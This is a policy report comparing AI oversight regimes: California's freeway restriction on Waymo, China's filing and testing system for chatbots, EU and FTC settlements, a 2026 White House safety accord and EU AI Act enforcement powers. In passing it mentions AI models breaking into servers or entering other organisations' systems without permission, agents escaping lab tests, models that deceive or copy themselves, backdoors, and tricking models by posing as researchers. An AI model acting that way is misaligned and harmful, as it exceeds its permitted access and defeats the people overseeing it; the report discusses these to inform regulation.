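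On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. By 18 November the DMV had not said when it would lift the restriction.

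This probably wasn't the first restriction. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after similar incidents on 18 May. If so, neither the earlier measures nor Waymo's gradual return to freeways solved the problem. The DMV responded by tightening the limits, as the enforcement pyramid recommends, only six days after the first November incident.

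The restriction was also much easier to impose than a suspension. Waymo's rides on ordinary streets, more than half a million a week, continued. A suspension would have stranded those passengers and given the company a far stronger reason to fight. We can't tell whether the DMV, without a milder option, would have suspended Waymo or made another informal request.

The new powers may not last. According to Inside Global Tech, the California Teamsters union has vowed to take legal action over the 2026 rules, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

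An AI regulator could copy much of this system. It could list the changes that need approval, such as longer unsupervised sessions or a new type of customer, and keep any restriction in force until the developer shows that it has fixed the fault. But it would have more trouble finding out when to act. Bystanders can see and film three robotaxis in a construction zone, whereas the only record of a model breaking into a server may be in the developer's own logs.

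## China's filing system for generative AI services

Developers must let China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), test their models before launch, so it doesn't have to rely on their logs. This power comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, which requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this covers nearly every chatbot and image generator offered to the public. The Measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory test.

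### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained a chatbot and wants to launch it. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise reconstructed the filing process that follows, using official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who guide AI companies through it.

The company normally starts with an older procedure, the algorithm registry, which China created in 2022 for systems that recommend videos or products. The 2022 rules let a company register up to ten working days after launch, and lawyers regard this step as largely a formality. For a public chatbot, the regulator also requires the company to complete a separate and much harder filing of the model before launch.

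Before applying, the company assesses its own model by checking samples of its training data and asking the model more than a thousand test questions. The technical document TC260-003 set out these tests in February 2024, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company writes up the results in a report that three people must sign: its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of checking that the service is legal. The company can miss a requirement if it shows that another measure works as well or explains how it will comply later, which makes the report a little like a safety case.

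The company sends this report to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, its instructions for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also sets up accounts so that officials, or testers they hire, can question the model. If they are unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes several times.

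The application then goes to the national CAC, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it lists the service on its website with a filing number. The company must display the model's name and number prominently in its product.

The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, such as whether a company can start the full filing itself or must wait for the regulator to ask, and whether every provincial office runs its own tests. They also said the procedure kept changing. Officials stay in contact with a company after launch, and the company is supposed to repeat its own assessment after an important update, though the rules do not define "important".

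A filing can also cover some devices and leave out others. In November 2026 Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI service, completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline shown alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). This requirement works like staged availability, because Apple needed a further filing to reach more of its users.

### Registration for products built on a filed model

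A company whose product directly calls a model that has already completed filing only has to register the product with the local office of the CAC. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign developers enter the Chinese market, explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company needs the full filing if it develops a model, fine-tunes one (trains it further for a particular purpose) or runs one independently. A foreign company can therefore usually avoid the full filing by building on an approved Chinese model.

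Registration saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. It also gives model developers a commercial reason to file, since their business customers can't use this lighter route with an unfiled model. However, a product's danger depends on more than its model. For example, a company could take a model that officials had tested as a chatbot and give it access to customers' email accounts.

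### The tests that developers run

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, incorporated most of TC260-003 and came into effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but developers are unlikely to complete a filing unless they show that they meet it. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion and separatism, pornography, and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people, such as invading their privacy or endangering their health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

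| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% safe |
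| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

These thresholds are the same in both documents. The developer must update its question banks every month and its library of at least 10,000 keywords every week. The national standard added rules for models that run on users' own devices and regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

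The limit on needless refusals prevents a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would give no unsafe answers and score 100% on the questions it should refuse, but it would fail the last test in the table. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

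Provincial offices often require higher scores than those in the standard. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 risky questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a refusal rate of 97%. NetEase gains if developers think the tests are hard, but the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing also suggest that the published minimum is often not enough.

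### What a 90% pass rate allows

The standard allows 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000 questions. If a model is close to that limit, luck affects whether it passes. The following figures show this, assuming that each question is drawn independently from all the risky questions the developer might have asked.

| Share of answers that are unsafe | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
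| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The sample is therefore large enough to distinguish a model that fails 8% of the time from one that fails 12%. But the developer writes the questions, and easier questions would make any model look safer.

The pass rate is also an average across all risks, with no minimum for each one. The bank needs only 20 questions about endangering someone's health. If it holds 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of these, and a model that answered all ten dangerously would lose only one percentage point.

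Users should see fewer unsafe answers than these figures imply, because the test applies to the model's output before filtering and most users don't ask questions designed to provoke such answers. For political or offensive content, a 90% pass rate with filters may achieve what officials want. That rate would be far too low for requests for help with weapons, because an attacker refused nine times could ask again. By comparison, the hypothetical condition for week-long sessions described earlier allowed one failure in 473 runs.

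The standard's tests also don't require anyone to try to trick the model. A developer can ask a forbidden question once and record the refusal, without checking whether the model would answer a user who claimed to be doing academic research. Officials may try harder to trick the model in their own tests, but they don't publish their questions.

### How many services have completed filing

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered 955 products built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures for 2023 filings and for 2026 are differences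 between official totals.

| Period | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 105 for 2023 and 2024 together |
| 2024 | 238 | (included above) |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 48 filings in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and 133 in September and October. The increase may be because more companies are applying or because officials are processing applications faster. One of the lawyers interviewed in 2024 said the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full process for riskier models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

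Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). This is the best recent figure, but it probably understates the wait. An average of completed filings would leave out companies still revising their models, and it may not count the time spent preparing an application. Other provinces may also be slower.

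### Why the list contains no refusals

The CAC publishes nothing about a service until it accepts the filing. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again. An application can therefore go through five rounds, or stop after the third because the company has given up, without officials ever having to record a refusal.

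The regulator has not explained this choice, but like the withdrawal of a drug or merger application, it spares both sides a formal refusal. It also means that outsiders cannot work out a pass rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed filing. The other 55% cannot be treated as a failure rate, because universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

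A regulator could also publish the number of applications, the number withdrawn and the median number of rounds without naming any company, much as CFIUS does for foreign investments in the United States. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a system improves nearly every model or drives half the applicants away.

### A licence, a negotiation or a political filter

Researchers disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by refusing to accept filings until they were satisfied with the model. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Both may be right about different products, because the lighter route is a registration.

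Sheehan's view fits the evidence better for a company that offers its own chatbot to the public, because officials test the model before launch and can keep it off the market. The law firm Han Kun (2026) also treats filing this way. In March 2026 it called filing the "identity card" of a generative AI service and listed it among the qualifications that investors check before investing in a company.

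Officials nevertheless use the power to negotiate more than to exclude. Beijing's personal guidance is one sign of this, and city governments have reasons to want their companies to succeed. Beijing's municipal government advertised in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. Developers also help to write the tests, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company were among the drafters of the national standard. Without a count of the companies that gave up, the published figures can't show whether almost every applicant eventually passes.

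Officials negotiate mostly about political content. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups, but only 20 for each of the others. Its minimum requirements for keywords and for questions the model should refuse cover only those two groups. Everyone with inside knowledge who spoke to Bit Wise expected the official tests to focus on content as well. This emphasis predates chatbots. China's earlier rules on AI-generated media already banned content that harmed the "nation's image", and the algorithm registry came out of those rules and the ones on recommendation systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

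By contrast, dangerous capabilities have become less prominent in the standards. TC260-003 told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological weapons. It set no tests for these. The draft national standard then dropped the passage. The 31 risks listed in the final version include no such capabilities, so a developer could meet the published minimum without asking its model any questions about biological weapons.

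The system is therefore good evidence that a regulator can get developers to change their models before launch, but weak evidence about frontier safety. Most of the changes are also fairly cheap, since adding keywords and training a model to refuse more questions costs far less than giving up a capability that customers will pay for. The CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities to a process that already gives it access to models, but it would need different experts and much stricter limits on failure rates.

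### What lets the regulator insist on changes

The CAC's threat is credible mainly because a company may not launch a public chatbot until officials act. As when a regulator stops a review clock, officials lose little by sending a model back, while the company loses customers to rivals that have already filed.

Other businesses enforce the rules too. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told their developers that they lacked the permits required under China's earlier rules on AI-generated media, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023). A company without a filing may have trouble reaching customers even if no official has noticed it. Investors' checks add to the pressure to file.

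The penalties in the Interim Measures are mild by comparison. The April 2023 draft included fines and an order to stop using generative AI to provide services, but the final version dropped both, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first tell a company to correct the problem, and suspend the service only if the company refuses or the violation is serious. This sequence resembles the lower and middle steps of the enforcement pyramid.

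Enforcement after launch has since expanded. By July 2026, the first phase of a national campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.07.01-2026.07.31）* (2026). The two lists held 2,200 services and products three months later, less than a sixth of that number. The campaign's total may include minor violations and products that didn't need to file, but it suggests that checks before launch miss many violations.

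An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and rules for AI services that imitate human companions followed in July. One such service completed filing in September or October. The government's main economic planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on a national AI law. That law could give the filing system a firmer legal basis than interim rules.

Companies can avoid some of the pressure by selling to businesses instead of the public, although industry insiders say officials sometimes require a filing for those products too. Companies can also launch abroad while they wait for a decision at home. A developer that expects to earn most of its money overseas loses less from a delay in China, so the CAC has less influence over it.

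### What other countries could copy

Several parts of China's filing system could work in countries with other political systems. A regulator elsewhere could require test accounts before launch, publish minimum scores, limit needless refusals, and let companies register products built on a model it has already tested. It could also ask app stores to check for a filing number. None of this requires censorship, but the legislature would have to require the regulator's acceptance before launch. Voluntary testing before release, as in the United States, gives officials access to a model but no power to block its launch.

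Other parts depend heavily on China's political system. A Chinese company is unlikely to persuade a court to overrule the CAC or to win a public fight with it. The CAC also controls online content generally, so a developer that resists over one product may fear trouble with all its others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown from 2020 to late 2022 in which the Communist Party reasserted control over technology companies, and their executives will remember it. In Europe or the United States, a developer could go to court over repeated demands for unexplained changes, and American free speech law would probably bar officials from requiring approved answers about politics.

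The Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese government loosened restrictions on AI between 2022 and early 2025 because it wanted economic growth. The filing system began during that period, when the government also removed the fines from the Interim Measures.

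## Binding commitments and consent orders in place of a prohibition

A company in Europe or the United States can fight its regulator in court for years, so the two sides often settle. The company agrees to stop some conduct and avoids a finding that it broke the law. The regulator gets an enforceable result within months, but it loses the public proof of wrongdoing that would have helped victims claim compensation, and a precedent that other companies could have used to judge what the law allows.

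An invented example shows why a regulator might accept a settlement that only reduces the harm. Suppose one feature of a model does 10 units of harm a month and would stay on sale for 60 months. To prohibit it, the regulator must fight a case that lasts 36 months, costs the equivalent of 30 units and has a 70% chance of success. On average, the case prevents 0.7 × 24 × 10 = 168 units of harm, for a net gain of 138. If the developer instead agrees in month 3 to changes that halve the harm, the regulator prevents 57 × 5 = 285 units and spends perhaps 5, for a net gain of 280. The settlement is worth about twice as much as the case, although half the harm continues.

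That assumes the developer keeps its commitments. If the changes are in force only half the time, the net gain falls to 137.5, slightly less than the gain from going to court. The figures also leave out the effect of a ruling on other developers, which could be worth more than everything else in the example.

Frontier models go out of date so quickly that a three-year case might prevent no harm. Almost any settlement then looks good to the regulator, but the developer knows this and can offer very little. The regulator is in a much stronger position if it can suspend the feature while the case continues.

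### How the European Commission makes a promise binding

Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition procedure, sets out four steps:

1. The Commission investigates and sends the company a preliminary assessment of its concerns.
2. The company offers commitments to meet those concerns.
3. The Commission publishes a summary of the offer and gives rivals, customers and anyone else affected at least a month to comment. The company may then have to improve its offer.
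4. The Commission makes the commitments binding, often for a fixed period, and closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law.

If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without proving the original offence. It can also impose daily penalties until the company complies. It may reopen the case if the company breaks a commitment or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially. Under the Regulation's preamble, commitments are not appropriate where the Commission intends to impose a fine, so they are unsuitable for the worst offences.

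A company can promise more than the European Commission could have ordered. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a commitment by the diamond company De Beers to stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian producer. The court reasoned that a company offering commitments knowingly accepts that they may go further than an order would. This gives the Commission a lot of freedom, but courts rarely check whether it asked for too much, and Alrosa lost a major customer because of a commitment De Beers had made.

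The Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for online platforms, and Article 93(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission make commitments binding on developers of general-purpose models.

### How a US consent order works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, starts by investigating and drafting a complaint. The company negotiates an order with FTC staff and signs it, usually without admitting the allegations, and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The commissioners then vote on whether to accept the order provisionally. If they accept it, they publish it for 30 days of public comment, then make it final, change it or withdraw from the agreement. Orders in consumer protection cases typically last 20 years.

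The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the company violates an order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation. Suppose a developer had agreed in an order to limit unsupervised sessions to eight hours and then let 10,000 sessions run longer. If a court counted each session as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $531 million, though the court could set a far lower amount.

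### What happened when companies broke their promises

In December 2009 Microsoft settled a European case about supplying its own web browser with Windows. For five years it had to show European users a screen that let them choose a rival browser. By November 2010 people had used the screen to download 84 million browsers. But Microsoft left it out of a Windows update from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it.

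Microsoft blamed a technical error. It was responsible for reporting on its own compliance, and in December 2011 it had told the Commission that it was complying. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, later conceded that the Commission had been naive to rely on this. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking a commitment. The fine was about 1% of Microsoft's annual turnover, or €37 for each user who missed the screen. A large advantage of a binding promise is that the Commission did not have to reargue whether Microsoft's original conduct was illegal.

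Facebook's order required more supervision. The FTC had accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Under the 2012 order, Facebook had to stop misleading people about privacy, get their consent before overriding their settings, and have an outside assessor review its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessment for the two years to February 2017 and found the controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that data on millions of its users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

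The FTC investigated after the press reported the leak in 2018, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC calculated that this was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. A new 20-year order required an independent privacy committee on the board, an outside assessor with more duties, and regular certifications of compliance signed by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

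Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the deal. They objected that it left Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising largely intact and released its executives from liability without a full investigation of their role. The majority replied that a court would probably have given the FTC less, after years of litigation. Because the case settled, there is no court ruling to show which side was right. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order as well, but Meta disputed this.

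| Company | Promise became binding | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2009 | €561 million, March 2013 |
| Google | October 2011 | $22.5 million, August 2012 |
| Twitter | March 2011 | $150 million, May 2022 |
| Facebook | 2012 | $5 billion, July 2019 |

Google's penalty for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking equalled about four hours of its revenue that year. The FTC said Twitter began using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising in 2013, and penalised the company nine years later. These cases show that regulators do penalise companies for breaking binding commitments, though often late. They can't show how often companies break commitments undetected.

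### Which merger remedies worked

Merger cases give a better idea of the overall success rate, because the FTC has followed up both its successes and its failures. *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017) covered 89 orders that let mergers proceed with changes. Researchers studied 50 of them by interviewing companies in each market and collecting sales data. They sent questionnaires about another 15, mostly involving shops and health clinics, and reviewed the remaining 24, all pharmaceutical, using information the agency already had.

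The FTC judged that more than 80% of the orders in the 50 detailed cases had preserved or restored competition. Every sale of a complete, working business succeeded. When the merging companies sold only selected assets, such as a few products or a factory, about 70% of the sales succeeded. Buyers of selected assets sometimes lacked systems or staff they needed, and some did not tell the FTC about their difficulties. The few orders on mergers between suppliers and their customers, which mostly restricted conduct, also succeeded.

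John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, criticised the study for relying on interviews and market shares instead of measuring how prices changed. A buyer can stay in business while customers pay more than they did before the merger. The success rate also includes cases in which competition took years to recover. Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2014) pooled earlier research and found that prices generally rose even after mergers that regulators had approved with remedies. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, responded that Kwoka had too few cases, from too few industries, to support general conclusions about policy.

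The evidence on both sides gives reason to prefer remedies that need little supervision. A company that has sold a business no longer controls it, but a promise about conduct needs checking for as long as it lasts. Most promises an AI developer could make are about conduct. The closest equivalent to selling a business is probably removing a feature entirely.

### TikTok Lite and AliExpress

In spring 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission was worried that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and on 17 April gave TikTok 24 hours to supply its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act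 and said it intended to suspend the programme through interim measures. Two days later TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme.

On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made two commitments binding. TikTok would withdraw the rewards programme from the whole EU and would not launch another that got round the withdrawal. For a breach, the Commission could impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The first commitment is easy to monitor, because anyone with the app can see whether it offers rewards. Compliance with the second is easier to dispute, because TikTok could design a different kind of reward and say that it was not a replacement.

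In effect, the Commission got a ban on the programme without having to prove that the programme was illegal. TikTok gave up a new feature in two countries, which was probably a small loss. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of threatening immediate suspension than for a company's willingness to give up something central to its business. The case also left open whether another platform could launch a similar programme.

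The AliExpress settlement of June 2025 was much broader. The online marketplace promised to improve how it detects illegal products, such as medicines sold through hidden links, and how it handles complaints. It also made commitments on verifying sellers, explaining its advertising and recommendations, and giving researchers access to data. The Commission needs to keep supervising these promises, since one visit to the site can't show whether its detection systems work. Breaking any of them would count as a breach of the Digital Services Act.

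The Commission kept part of the case open. On the same day, it announced a preliminary finding that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. Settling only some of the issues let the Commission secure quick improvements and still pursue the most serious charge, which could lead to a fine.

### X's undertaking on Grok

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had questioned Google and Meta, asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. The DPC had never before used its power to seek an urgent court order of this kind. It said X had refused to stop using the data or to delay the next version of Grok.

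On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of personal data it had collected from posts between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the undertaking permanent, and the court ended the case. There was no fine and no ruling on whether the training had been lawful. A company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks punishment for contempt, so X's undertaking was much firmer than the informal pause Meta had agreed to in June.

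The undertaking was narrow, however. It covered less than three months of data and did not require X to withdraw any version of Grok. Outsiders could not check which posts X used. The undertaking also left open whether training on such posts is legal, and the DPC asked the EU's privacy regulators for the opinion that later shaped Meta's plans. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. The undertaking had protected one set of data while the regulator worked out its position, which is a sensible use of a quick settlement as long as the inquiry follows.

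### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September 2026 has a similar structure to Facebook's 2019 order, with an outside assessor and a board committee. But no regulator had opened a case against the companies, and no court or agency made the promises binding. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of controls:

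- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

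Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's wording on hacking follows disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures in some form, or had previously committed to them.

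It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on the following dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. The dates come from the White House statement that Stan reported.

| Promise | Date | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
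| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | How strict the controls must be |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | What counts as the minimum |
| Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee | 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds a failure |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement it still called nonbinding. In January journalists can ask each company for the name of its auditor, but a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that ends in 2028.

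The accord's lack of a definition of independence may matter even more. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to review only a narrow part of them and then issues a favourable report. The accord does not rule this out. Desai's company sells assessments of AI systems and would gain from stricter rules for assessors, but Facebook's experience supports the concern. Its assessor worked under a binding order and still found the privacy controls effective. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

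*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the government had announced no way of enforcing it. The task force has since taken a sterner tone. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But such a warning has little force unless developers can see what the government would do next.

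One possible next step is an FTC case. After seven companies made an earlier set of voluntary pledges at the White House in 2023, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the FTC could use its power over deceptive practices to oversee them, and that the companies' safety tests would produce useful evidence. Similarly, if a developer now advertised an independent audit by a firm it secretly controlled, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving customers and demand a consent order. The order would make the four layers enforceable against that developer, with a penalty for each violation.

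This route works only for misleading claims. A developer that openly announced it had missed the deadline would be breaking its promise without deceiving anyone. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates. That could make the threat of a case more believable, or make the FTC reluctant to embarrass a project he helps run.

### When a settlement hides a retreat

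A settlement strengthens a regulator when the company gives up more than it would expect to lose by fighting, or gives it up much sooner. TikTok faced suspension within days, so it had a reason to offer a complete withdrawal. The companies at the White House faced no comparable threat, and refusing to sign would probably have lost them some goodwill but no sales. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose.

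The accord could still be a useful first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it largely positive and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but sees unanswered questions. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, and committed to them whether or not the law requires them. By contrast, the companies' earlier pledges were to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. The accord would become a retreat if it led Congress to drop a binding rule that it would otherwise have passed, but we can't yet tell whether that will happen.

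Talks can also delay a stronger case. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's search results in 2010, partly because Google gave its own shopping service better placement than its rivals. Google offered three sets of commitments, and in February 2014 Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, was ready to accept the third. Rivals objected that it would not help them, and the Commission abandoned the deal that September. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The settlement would have ended the case a decade earlier, but it would have left Europe without a ruling that such favouritism can be illegal. Rivals' comments exposed the offer's weakness, which is a good reason for an AI regulator to publish proposed commitments before it accepts them.

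A precedent is most useful when a question is new and many companies face it. If every developer is about to sell week-long unsupervised sessions, for example, a regulator that strikes a private bargain with the first must start again with the second. It can partly avoid this by settling the urgent part of a case and pursuing the rest, as the Commission did with AliExpress. It can also treat companies differently according to what they offer. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments to improve its public archive of advertisements and fined X €120 million for several breaches, including shortcomings in X's archive.

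## The EU's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also make an AI developer's promises binding. This is one step in a sequence that starts with a request for documents and can end with the recall of a model. The Commission has had all of these powers since 2 August 2026, and they apply to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

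### From a request for documents to a recall

| Provision | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | The information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | Request documents and answers |
| Article 92(1)(a) | The information it already has "is insufficient" | Evaluate the model, with access to it |
| Article 92(1)(b) | It wants "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" | Evaluate one of the most capable models |
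| Article 93(1)(a) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Request measures to meet the basic duties |
| Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | Request measures to reduce the risk |
| Article 93(1)(c) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Article 93(3) | The developer "offers commitments" during talks | Make the commitments binding |
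| Article 101 | The developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently" | Impose a fine |

Suppose the developer whose longest unsupervised test ran eight hours is already selling week-long sessions in Europe. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for its test records. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer must reply, and is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

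If a developer's reply to a request for documents leaves doubts, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. When the concern is a systemic risk, the Office can start testing without asking for documents first, for example after a formal alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Before any of these steps, officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.

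The first point of Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Oddly, it leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most capable models. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises these as assessing and reducing systemic risks, testing models, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. If a developer neglects them, the Commission can't request compliance under the first point. It has to either evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or go straight to a fine.

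The other oddity is that the most severe measures have the least demanding condition. The Commission must evaluate a model before it requests a new safeguard under the second point, but the third point, on restriction, withdrawal and recall, contains no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a model without having evaluated it. A court would probably not accept such a request, because EU law requires these measures to be proportionate, which is hard to show without evidence. In practice the Commission will almost certainly want an evaluation first.

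Only developers of models with systemic risk can offer binding commitments, and they must do so during the dialogue. Unlike competition law, Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to ask rivals and customers for comments on an offer.

### What makes a request bite

*Article 101* backs these requests with fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the developer breaks one of its duties, withholds information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to the model or ignores a requested measure.

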